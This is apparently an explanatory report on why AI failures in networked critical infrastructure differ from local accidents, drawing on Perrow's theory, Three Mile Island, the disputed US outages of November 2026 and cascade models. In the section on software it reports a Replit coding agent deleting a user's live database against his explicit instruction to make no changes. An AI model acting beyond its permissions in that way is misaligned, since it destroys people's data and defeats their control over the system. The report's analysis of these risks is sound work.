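# Why a failure of networked AI in critical infrastructure differs from a local accident

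## Local accidents, system accidents and the terms of the comparison

Critical infrastructure means the systems that supply a society's basic necessities: power, water, communications, transport, payments, health care and food distribution. Automatic controls have run parts of these systems for decades. Operators now also use artificial intelligence (AI), software that mostly learns its behaviour from data, whereas older programs follow rules that people wrote. Many of these systems depend on one another, and some researchers argue that an AI failure in one would therefore be a different kind of event from a conventional industrial accident. It could reach many places at once, possibly without anyone knowing why.

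A *local accident* is a failure whose direct harm stays within one site or machine, while the society around it keeps working and can help. When a boiler explodes in a factory, for example, the blast injures only people nearby. The telephones in the next street still work, and an ambulance takes the injured to a hospital that has power. Investigators later examine the wreckage, find the seam that failed and warn other owners of the same model before they use theirs again.

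A *network failure* disables services at many sites because those sites are connected or share a component. Help is then harder to send because the helpers may need what has failed. Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg's 2020 study for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, gives the example of Superstorm Sandy, which struck the United States in 2012. Power cuts hampered the removal of flood water, and the fuel shortages that followed delayed both emergency vehicles and repairs to the power supply. AI played no part in that, and everyone could at least see that the storm was the cause. Investigators may also have no time to warn other owners if hundreds of sites already run the faulty component.

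### Perrow's two dimensions

Much of the vocabulary for sorting such failures comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who published the book *Normal Accidents* in 1984. In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), he reduced the theory to two properties of a system.

One property is *interactive complexity*, which means that a system's parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators do not expect. A chemical plant may use the waste heat of one process to warm another, so trouble in the first can surface in the second, where nobody is looking for it. On an assembly line, which Perrow calls linear, a breakdown in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. Perrow associates interactive complexity with features such as parts that sit close together, feedback loops, controls that serve several purposes, and instruments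 that give only indirect measurements.

The other property is coupling. A system has *tight coupling* when there is little slack or time between its parts, so a fault in one quickly affects the next. Work cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, and the only spare equipment and people are those planned in advance. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a review of the book on a US patient-safety site, applies the idea to medicine. It describes many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled, because a process begun there must finish within a certain time. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, somebody else can take the class, or the class can wait a week.

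Perrow made these properties the axes of a chart. He classed most manufacturing as linear and loosely coupled, and dams, railways and power grids as linear and tightly coupled. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft were complex and tightly coupled, the combination that worried him. He placed them by judgement, and some of the placements are debatable. Carhart and colleagues, for example, count the New York power cut of 2003 among eight infrastructure failures that arose at least partly from unexpected interactions, which are unusual in a linear system.

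Perrow used the chart to distinguish two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, something breaks, and people can understand what follows even if they cannot stop it. In a *system accident*, which he also called a "normal accident", several failures, possibly all small, interact in a way that nobody foresaw. Component failures cause far more accidents, and he thought people could prevent those. He did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. Later writers have been less careful with the distinction. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023), an essay that applies the theory to AI, treats Chernobyl as proof of Perrow's foresight.

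Perrow argues that some accidents are unavoidable because anything in a system can fail, including the design, the procedures and the operators. Designers add alarms, buffers and backups for the failures they foresee, but they cannot foresee every combination. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 41 billion possible sets of four. Almost none of those sets would do any harm, which makes it very hard to find the few that would. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Normal Accidents* gives a simple example in which two components fail and together start a fire and silence the fire alarm. People have time to work out what is happening in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one the fault spreads before they understand it.

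Reorganising the staff does not easily prevent system accidents. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But if the system is also complex, control has to be decentralised, because only operators close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once, though a rival school of researchers thinks that the best-run organisations do prevent such accidents. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though he expected them to be rare.

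A system accident can happen without a broken part. Carhart and colleagues describe a 2019 disruption at London's Victoria and London Bridge stations that also involved no AI. Every component behaved as its designers intended. The power system did not fail outright, and the signals that reached the backup systems were not enough to start them.

Perrow supplied some of the best evidence against applying his theory too broadly. Many computers and embedded chips were liable to misread the date when the year 2000 arrived, and he was among those who feared that their failures would combine. After an enormous repair effort, some cash machines, card systems, power plants and traffic lights did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He wrote that the theory suits single hard-wired systems, such as a reactor or an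 aircraft, which may be only loosely linked to one another. Anyone who applies it to a whole country's infrastructure therefore has to show that the systems within it are tightly linked.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow built the theory on one accident, at Three Mile Island, which shows the difference between two things that people tend to confuse when they discuss AI. This account mostly follows the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

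The plant stood near Middletown, Pennsylvania. In a reactor of its type, one loop of water carries heat away from the core, and water in a second loop absorbs that heat and turns to steam, which drives a turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding the second loop stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, and when pressure rose in the first loop, a relief valve opened to release it, all as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, while the instruments in the control room indicated that it was shut.

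Cooling water was now escaping as steam, and the staff did not know it. No instrument measured the water level over the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation and nobody had seen a need for one. The staff judged the level from a neighbouring tank, the pressurizer, which regulates pressure in the loop. They assumed that the core was under water as long as the pressurizer held enough, so they did not realise that the core was uncovered. *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, puts the loss at 700 gallons a minute through the stuck valve and more than 100 through another line, against 50 coming in.

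The operators thought the system had too much water rather than too little. The emergency water was close to filling the pressurizer, which they wanted to avoid, so they cut back the flow. The falling pressure made the main coolant pumps shake, so they turned those off. Both steps would have made sense if the valve had been shut. Together they uncovered the core, which overheated and partly melted.

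Perrow counted four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. He credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, also cite his account of two pressure gauges whose conflicting readings added to the confusion. They conclude that an AI system which reports only that something is wrong is easier to repair than one which gives a misleading reason.

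The NRC still lists "personnel error" among the causes. Perrow objected to the habit of blaming operators, because they had followed their training and the designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could produce the readings the operators saw. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since the operators' actions did uncover the core, but the instrument readings gave them a reason for each one.

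The NRC estimates that the accident gave the roughly two million people in the area an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and it reports no detectable effect on anyone's health. It is less clear how close the plant came to a far worse accident. Bianchi and colleagues write that thousands of people nearly died, and Perrow thought that the core had come close to breaching its containment. But the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports in *Three Mile Island Accident* that samples taken in 1988 showed much less damage to the reactor vessel than experts had expected.

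By the definition above, this was a local accident. The direct harm stayed at one plant, the surrounding region could send help, and the industry had time to learn. Regulators afterwards changed operator training, control-room instruments and emergency planning across the United States. The accident also showed that people can lose track of a machine when no AI is involved and the trouble does not spread. For about two hours, trained people at the controls did not understand what the machine was doing.

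### Three grades of diagnosis

Diagnosing a fault can mean *detecting* it, *isolating* it or *explaining* it. At Three Mile Island, alarms detected almost at once that something was wrong. Isolating the fault, which means knowing which part to disconnect or shut off, took about two hours. Explaining why it happened and what it did took years.

Explaining the Three Mile Island accident took years. The first camera did not enter the reactor vessel until July 1982, according to Dickinson College's archive on the accident, and its pictures showed far more melting than anyone had expected. The public learned only in early 1985 that uranium fuel had melted. Thirteen months later, a government scientist estimated that as much as 70% of the core material had melted, the Los Angeles Times reported in *70% of TMI Core Melted in Accident, Scientist Estimates*. An operator can often manage an emergency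 without such knowledge, but a regulator needs at least some of it to decide whether other plants of the same design may keep running.

*Opacity* is the degree to which people cannot tell why a system produced a given output. *Diagnosability* is whether operators can identify a fault, within a limited time, from what they can observe. Opaque systems are often hard to diagnose, but the two properties can vary separately. A gauge for the water level over the core would have made the fault at Three Mile Island much easier to diagnose without making the reactor any simpler. A fault in an opaque system can also be easy to locate. If an AI fraud filter begins to reject every card payment at a bank, perhaps nobody can say why, but anyone can see which part to switch off.

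### Spread and diagnosis together

Real accidents can now be sorted by whether the harm stayed in one place and whether responders knew the cause in time to act on it.

The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976 with a few hours' warning, and only a few people died. Perrow compares it with the Vaiont dam in Italy, where there was no warning and 3,000 died. A flooded valley is large to call a single "site", but the water followed one river and people could see what was failing. In July 2024, by contrast, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, though the company traced the crashes to the update within hours.

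The air-traffic stoppage of 13 November 2026 halted flights across the United States for about five hours, according to CBS News in *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). The head of the Federal Aviation Administration did not give a detailed cause until 18 days later, MPR News reported in *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

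| | Cause clear early | Cause clear late |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm contained** | Teton Dam, 1976: visible failure, one river valley | Three Mile Island, 1979: one plant, about two hours of misreading |
| **Harm spread** | CrowdStrike outage, 2024: computers worldwide, faulty update found within hours | US ground stop, 2026: flights nationwide, detailed cause given after 18 days |

The ground stop fits its cell least well, because technicians had flights moving again the same day and only the last grade of diagnosis, the explanation, was slow.

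The published explanations do not identify AI as a factor in any of the four cases. The cases do show that coupling, opacity and diagnosability can vary separately. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand, while a reactor can confuse its operators without interrupting the next town's power supply. The AI failure that worries people requires all three problems at once: a fault that spreads quickly, in a component whose behaviour nobody can explain, with too little information for operators to find the part they should disconnect. The ground stop comes closest, but it involved routers and cables, which engineers could take apart and eventually understood.

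### General AI and narrower tools

*General AI* means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, as opposed to a tool built for one task. There is no agreed test for when AI becomes general. Infrastructure has long relied on narrow tools, and even these can be baffling. Williams and Yampolskiy recall the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted their own settings based on how a plant responded. If the plant ran smoothly for long enough, the controller had too little variation to learn from, and its estimates drifted. Then, with no obvious trigger, the plant began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied the missing variation, the estimates recovered and the plant settled down again. The drift is an example of a *latent fault*, a defect that has no effect until particular conditions occur together.

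A narrow AI tool can also do wide damage if it operates in a tightly coupled system. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, imagine software that forecasts electricity prices and switches power stations on and off in response. An engineer elsewhere accidentally puts test data showing a huge power surplus into a public feed, and within seconds the software shuts down several large plants and blacks out a region.

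A general model, unlike a program built only to forecast prices, can do many unrelated jobs. The same model could forecast prices for a power company, schedule nurses at a hospital and answer a bank's customers, so all three organizations might come to depend on one piece of software. Arnold and Toner expected AI to be pervasive in a way that reactors and space shuttles never were, and that expectation fits general models better than the single-purpose programs in most of their scenarios.

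Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that an AI system could do harm only through the power people put directly in its control. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues called AI systems highly specialised and placed them on Perrow's chart as complex but loosely coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another. They expected future systems to be complex and tightly coupled. Both descriptions now need to be read with care, because *AI agents*, systems that use software tools to take actions as well as produce text, have since come into ordinary use. To keep the coupling loose when a language model controls a car, Bianchi and colleagues proposed a screen on which a person confirms each operation before the car carries it out. A company that lets an agent act without such a step gains speed but loses a pause in which someone might notice a mistake.

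## How AI enters critical infrastructure, and the dispute over the outages of November 2026

AI can contribute to an infrastructure failure in at least five ways. It can control equipment, advise the people who control it, write or change software and settings, or search for security flaws, which helps both defenders and attackers. AI data centres can also contribute because they use a great deal of electricity and run services that other organisations rely on. These routes differ in how much the AI can do before a person has to agree, so an investigator would need different records for each after a failure.

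### Equipment, advice and software

Driverless taxis are a plain case of AI controlling equipment. On 20 December 2025, a power cut not caused by AI left many of San Francisco's traffic lights dark. Waymo had designed its taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it may go. Waymo later explained that the power cut had produced so many requests at once that the answers came late. Cars in working order stood at junctions and added to the jams, and the company suspended the service. The software fully controlled steering and brakes but still depended on people for one small decision, and the staff could not keep up when hundreds of cars needed it at the same time.

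AI still seems to be rare in the live control of power grids, waterworks and air traffic. Operators mostly use it to forecast demand, plan maintenance and flag odd readings. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries advised against leaving safety decisions in industrial plants to language models and said people should remain responsible for safety.

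The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has an AI tool, SMART, that only makes recommendations to air traffic controllers. As Ryan reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers where aircraft are. An error in a tool like this would most plausibly cause delay. If it underestimated congestion, for example, staff might send more flights towards an airport than the runways could take. Controllers would then have to hold some back, but they would still see the true positions of the aircraft. That protection depends on staff checking the advice, and people tend to check less once a tool has been right for months.

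AI that writes or changes software varies in how much authority it has, from none to a great deal. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones. The damage was limited to one small project, but the agent could run a destructive command on live data without anyone's approval. If an operator gave an agent the same permission over a payment system or a network's settings, one bad command could affect every site that uses them.

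More often a person approves the change first, but this gives less protection than it seems to. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that an AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without any information about what else a fix will break, and that the person who approves the fix sees a recommendation, "not the systems it touches". Faulty code can also cause no trouble for months, and by the time it does, it may be hard to establish whether a person or a model wrote it.

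### Flaws, attacks and electricity

AI that defenders use to look for security flaws usually has no authority over the system it examines. It reports a weakness and people decide what to do. The best-known example is Anthropic's model Mythos. Anthropic said in 2026 that the model had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in existing software, according to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026). Forlini, citing CNBC, writes that Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Mythos had exposed.

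Service may fail because an attacker exploits a flaw before anyone repairs it, or because the repair itself breaks something. Attackers often give their AI agents more freedom than defenders give their tools, because attackers do not care what their agents damage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Both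 warnings concern attempts and intrusions, and neither agency blamed such an attack for the outages described below.

AI can also affect the grid through its demand for electricity, without making any decisions. In January 2025 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, published a review of an incident on 10 July 2024. Repeated faults on a transmission line in the eastern United States had caused brief dips in voltage. Protective equipment at data centres switched them to backup power, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, dropped off the grid almost at once. Voltage rose, and grid operators had to bring it down. A much larger loss of demand could unbalance the grid enough for power stations to disconnect automatically. Only part of the load lost in 2024 can have been AI, since data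 centres also do ordinary computing, but AI is a main reason companies are building such large ones.

The services in those buildings can fail too. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and the interface that other companies' programs use to reach OpenAI's models were slow or unavailable for hours. A business that had built one of these models into its booking system or help desk lost that function even if its own computers were working. The likely harm from such an outage depends on which tasks the business has given to the model and whether its staff can still do them by hand.

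### The pace of repairs

Operators must alter their software more often now that AI helps find flaws in it. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the rise to AI. The French technology site Clubic reported these figures in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), adding that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. Most repairs therefore fix flaws that nobody would have exploited, but an operator such as a bank cannot know in advance which ones.

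Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, a record, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Many flaws remain unfixed. In Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

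More repairs can mean more outages even if everybody is as careful as before. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 changes a month and one change in 2,000 causes an outage. It should expect an outage every two months. If the number of changes grows eightfold, about the growth in Microsoft's October figure, it should expect four a month. The bank's numbers are invented, and real banks' changes have probably not grown that much, because a bank may install hundreds of Microsoft's fixes as a single package. But the calculation also assumes that the risk per change stays the same, and it rises if staff have less time to test each one.

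Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that this was happening. He said there were so many fixes that staff could not always test each one fully, and that attackers could meanwhile exploit the flaws already known. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the November outages to "a deluge of patches". His company sells protection against the same threat, so he has an interest in how people see it, but Steinhauer's description is similar.

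Shah called the outages a failure of implementation, which suggests that better testing would prevent them. Steinhauer, by contrast, compared them to the disruption of closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is much better than letting it fall. He hopes that discoveries of flaws will peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems. Tangermann reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode expects the race between finding and fixing flaws to continue as models improve. Steinhauer's hope depends on companies removing flaws faster than stronger models find old ones and human or AI programmers add new ones. The backlog in Anthropic's list is not encouraging, although the list covers only the early months of the effort.

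### The outages of 12 to 18 November

The argument about AI and infrastructure became public in the United States in mid-November 2026. Within a week, separate failures interrupted Microsoft's email, the country's flights, transactions at several banks and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's largest spy agency. Apple and United Airlines also had problems. Reuters reported disruptions on every weekday from Thursday 12 November to the following Tuesday in *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026), published by The Straits Times.

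Microsoft's disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to the company's preliminary review, cited in EconoTimes's *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). Microsoft traced it to a bug introduced in July that caused the disruption when network traffic was higher and server capacity lower. The company also ruled out a cyberattack and the involvement of AI agents, according to Lichtenberg's *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (2026).

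The FAA halted flights on the Friday after a flood of data disrupted old equipment at 17 of its 22 regional control centres. By the next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy was pointing to L3Harris, a contractor that had been updating old technology at a remote site, Berger and Rose reported in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026). L3Harris later blamed two incompatible types of router and said a recent change from copper to fibre-optic cable had made the problem worse, according to NewsTalk 1320 KWHN's *FAA Ground Stop Blamed On Router Incompatibility* (2026).

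On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase's systems failed for hours, disrupting online banking, payments and the payment service Zelle, as Dina reported in *Chase blames a software bug for Monday's US online banking outages* (2026). Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank reported delays in transactions that involved Chase. Chase blamed a bug in an "on-premise hardware system", in a statement that Slashdot quoted in *JPMorgan Chase Glitch Disrupts Online Banking Across Major US Banks* (2026), and said the problem was not a cyberattack. An FBI official traced it to software that Chase had released earlier that day, Lichtenberg writes. The two explanations are compatible, since new releases often introduce bugs. Hackers also obtained some of Chase's marketing data at about that time, but the bank said the theft was unrelated to the outage, according to Boggs in *Chase Bank customers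 may be affected after hackers access marketing data* (2026).

The NSA's network went down on Tuesday. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the outage to maintenance, and Apple blamed its own failures on an internal update.

### Who blamed AI

Much of the confusion came from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, whose statements changed over five days. At a briefing on the evening of the ground stop, he said that investigators had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of interference by AI, Ryan reports. Three days later he told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. He was repeating a theory from a technology industry contact he would not name, that programs which write and repair their own code could overwhelm systems too slow to keep up. In the same interview he called the incidents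 "all individually unrelated" and said he was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack. On Tuesday he told reporters that new technology on top of very old computers had overwhelmed them, according to a Reuters story that Tangermann quotes. At a House hearing on Wednesday he said he was 98% confident that foreign adversaries had not hacked the systems.

Some of these remarks conflict less than they seem to. Outages with unrelated triggers can still share a contributing factor, such as an unusual number of updates. His 98% figure applied only to the possibility of an attack, not to whether AI played a part. But he offered no evidence for the contact's theory, and a second-hand opinion from an unnamed source is weak support for a claim about what broke in a particular computer.

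Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI industry, welcomed Mullin's Fox interview as an admission. He had already written in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code turned out to have caused Microsoft's outage on 13 November. Four days later, in *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* (2026), he set out three ways in which AI might be making infrastructure less reliable: inexperienced people use it to write code they do not understand, AI agents with unrestricted internet access can do harm while they pursue a task, and criminals and governments can use AI to attack.

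These mechanisms are reasonable, and the routes above include examples of all three, but the examples do not show which of them, if any, operated at Chase or the FAA. Marcus conceded that nobody knew how much was malice and how much incompetence, and he withdrew an incident at the rail company Amtrak that he had first counted in the pattern. He also told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid, and that outside researchers might be able to test their accounts against public logs. Microsoft's denial leaves room for his suspicion, because a company can truthfully rule out AI agents as the cause of an outage even if an AI tool helped a programmer write the faulty code in July.

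Three people familiar with private conversations in Congress gave the Washington Sun a different account. They said Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found, and that the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. Stanciuc, who summarised the story for The Next Web, noted that her outlet had not verified it independently. Some on-the-record statements support this account. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and to the "banking outages". Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that on 24 November Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, blamed the banks' recent glitches on real-time patching in response to AI.

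Moynihan made the most direct statement of any named banker. He can speak for his own bank, but the largest failure that week began at Chase. Bankers also have a reason to favor this explanation, because a bank looks more responsible if urgent repairs caused its outage than if a careless release did.

Clayton gave the most careful official account. He told the House committee that the incidents were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". According to Matishak's *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (2026), he also testified that companies were patching and upgrading faster because computing had advanced, and that mixtures of old and new equipment made this difficult. His testimony supports the idea of a general pressure, but he did not say that a fix for an AI-found flaw had caused any particular outage.

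Some headlines went further than the articles beneath them. The headline on Tangermann's article said banks and the NSA had admitted AI "caused" the outages, but the article describes people who broke systems while installing updates. Fortune's headline on Lichtenberg's article described bank accounts as "under attack from rogue AI", although he reports that the FAA, Microsoft and Chase had each given an explanation and none had blamed AI.

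### Direct cause, indirect pressure or coincidence

AI would be a *direct cause* of an outage if an AI system had issued a faulty command, written the code that failed or carried out an attack. It would be an *indirect pressure* if people had made a mistake while hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found. If neither happened, the outages came close together by *coincidence*, as far as AI is concerned. The answer may differ from one outage to another.

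| Outage | Published explanation | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12–13 November | Bug from July, high traffic, reduced capacity | Company rules out AI agents; who or what wrote the code is an open question |
| Ground stop, 13 November | Incompatible routers during a cable upgrade | Advisory AI tool had no connection to the main control systems |
| Chase, 16 November | Software bug, which an FBI official traced to a release that day | Unnamed sources and Warner's office blame patches for AI-found flaws |
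| NSA network, 17 November | Maintenance | Same sources as for Chase |
| Apple, mid-November | Internal update | No specific evidence either way |

The evidence suggests that AI did not cause the ground stop. Duffy said there was "no possible way" that SMART had contributed because the tool was not connected to STARS or ERAM, which engineers can check. The indirect explanation also fits poorly. Technicians were replacing old copper lines under a modernisation programme for which Congress had appropriated $12.5 billion, and the FAA would have needed to replace them even if AI had found no flaws. Microsoft's bug also dated from months before the October surge in patches, though ruling out a link would require examining why the July change was made.

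The indirect explanation is most plausible for the NSA and the banks. For Chase, it requires that AI found a flaw in the bank's software, that the bank hurried to fix it, and that this fix, rather than anything else in the Monday release, caused the failure. Public evidence shows that there was a release and that banks in general were under pressure to patch. The claim that the two were connected comes from unnamed or secondhand sources.

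Chase's records could settle most of this. Its change log should show what the release contained, which flaws it was meant to fix, and who or what had found them. Test records would show whether staff had skipped any of their usual steps. If the release was a routine feature update, the indirect explanation fails for Chase. To test for a direct cause, investigators would need the code's history, including any use of AI tools, and the access logs showing which people and programs had permission to change the live system. The same kinds of records would answer the question about Microsoft's July bug.

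Experts interviewed for ABC News's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) disagreed about how much the evidence shows. Arun Sundararajan of New York University thought that people had become dramatically better at detecting flaws but had not sped up to match in fixing them, which makes the officials' account plausible. His colleague Vasant Dhar said that no one had "fully explained anything" and that information was arriving in "dribs and drabs".

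Judging whether the outages were a coincidence requires knowing how many are normal. Six large organisations had trouble in one working week. If outages of that size happened independently and averaged one a week, six or more would occur in a week about once in 30 years, and it would be sensible to look for a common cause. If they averaged three a week, it would happen about four times a year. The rate also depends on which outages are counted. After flights had stopped across the country, reporters had good reason to cover a failure at United that delayed about 150 flights, but the same failure might have received little attention a month earlier.

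A longer record would help more than further argument about that one week. Operators could compare outages per thousand changes before and after the surge in AI-found flaws. If the rate stayed level while the number of changes rose, the volume of changes would explain the extra outages. If the rate also rose, and most among urgent security fixes, haste would be the better explanation. If neither the rate nor the number of changes rose at the organisations that failed, the case for indirect pressure would be much weaker, despite the bankers' testimony to Congress.

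## How a small fault spreads through connected systems

Most faults in a large network do not spread. Something breaks every day at any big bank or power company, but other equipment takes over the work and customers never hear of it. A *cascade* is a sequence in which each failure causes the next. It often spreads through the same arrangement that hides ordinary faults, in which working parts take on the load of a part that has stopped.

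### Load that moves to the survivors

Suppose ten servers share a load of 800 requests a second, and each can handle 100. They carry 80 each. If one fails, the other nine carry about 89 each and users notice nothing. If a second fails, the remaining eight carry 100 each, which is their limit. If a third fails, the remaining seven get about 114 each, which is more than they can handle. One of them stops, which raises the load to 133 each for the remaining six, then 160 for five, until all seven have stopped even though none of them had a fault of its own.

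The overload grows as the cascade proceeds, so later failures tend to come faster than early ones. The number of faults the group can survive depends on its load. It can lose five servers at a load of 500, two at 800, one at 900 and none at 950. As a company gains customers without buying servers, it can survive fewer failures, even though its service stays as good as before. Spare capacity costs money every day but helps on only a few days a year, so managers are always tempted to use it up.

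The seven remaining systems could keep running indefinitely if they rejected 100 of the 800 requests. Grid operators do something similar when they cut power to some districts to keep the others supplied.

### When each failure causes r more

A cruder model ignores load and simply counts failures, much as epidemiologists count infections. Suppose each failure causes *r* further failures on average. One fault then leads to *r* failures directly, those lead to *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the average total, including the original fault, is

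1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

The average is a poor guide to a typical fault because most cascades are much smaller and a few are much larger. The last two columns below use the Poisson distribution, the usual description of rare, independent events, for the number of further failures.

| *r* | Average total failures | Cascades that end within five failures | Cascades that reach 100 failures |
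|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 95% | practically none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 73% | about 2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 67% | about 7% |

At *r* = 1, each failure causes one more on average, and the sum has no limit. Any cascade still dies out by chance eventually, but it may grow to almost any size first, and in a real network only the number of parts limits its size. Above 1, some cascades continue until they run out of parts to break, though at *r* = 1.1 about 82% of faults still die out by themselves.

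A system close to the threshold can look healthy. At *r* = 0.99, more than a third of faults cause no further failure. About one in 60 leads to 1,000 failures or more, but an operator who deals with 20 faults in a year has roughly a 70% chance of seeing none of that size. In such a year, the repair log would look much like that of a system at 0.9, where the average cascade is a tenth as large. Small increases in *r* also have a far larger effect near the threshold. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 50 failures to the average cascade, compared with 0.04 for a rise from 0.50 to 0.51.

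In practice *r* varies. Among the ten servers, the first two failures cause no others and the third causes seven. *r* rises at busy times of day and during the cascade itself, so an estimate from quiet months may be far too low when a cascade happens.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communications for their controls, and communications equipment needs power. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues studied how this mutual dependence affects cascading failures.

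The model has two networks, A and B, whose internal links are random. Each node in A is paired with one in B, and a node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. When some of A's nodes are removed at random, their partners in B fail. The removal also cuts some healthy nodes in A off from the main body, so these fail along with their partners. The losses in B cut off other nodes there, whose partners in A then fail, and this continues back and forth until no more nodes fail or none are left.

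A single random network has a main body as long as its nodes average more than one link each, while a pair of interdependent networks needs an average of about 2.46. With an average of four links per node, a single network's main body shrinks as nodes are removed but lasts until 75% of them are gone. Two interdependent networks with the same average collapse completely once about 39% of the nodes in one of them are gone. At that point, the share of nodes still working in each network drops from 31% to zero. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, also contrasts the gradual breakdown of isolated networks with the abrupt collapse of interdependent ones.

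The collapse may not look abrupt from inside the system. If the initial loss is 40% of the nodes, slightly past the critical point, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues give a cascade of fifteen steps. The working share falls from 60% to 53%, then to 43% and 39%. After that the losses shrink until the eighth step removes only about 1.4 percentage points, and an observer could reasonably think that the worst was over. The losses then grow again, and the final steps take the working share from 22% to 18%, then to 11% and zero.

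Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, make random failures less dangerous in a single network, because a random fault will probably hit one of the many minor nodes. In the model, however, a hub in a dependent pair of networks may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does. So for the same average number of links, the pair is more fragile if the links are unevenly spread.

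Real systems rarely depend on each other so strictly. A telephone exchange has backup batteries, and a power station may run for some time after its data link drops. The fewer nodes that fail as soon as their partners do, the more the pair behaves like two separate networks, which shrink gradually.

### What a map of the network leaves out

Power engineers have a more basic objection, that a grid does not fail the way these models assume. The models treat a node as working if it has a connection. But electricity divides among all the available paths according to their resistance, and each line can carry only a limited amount.

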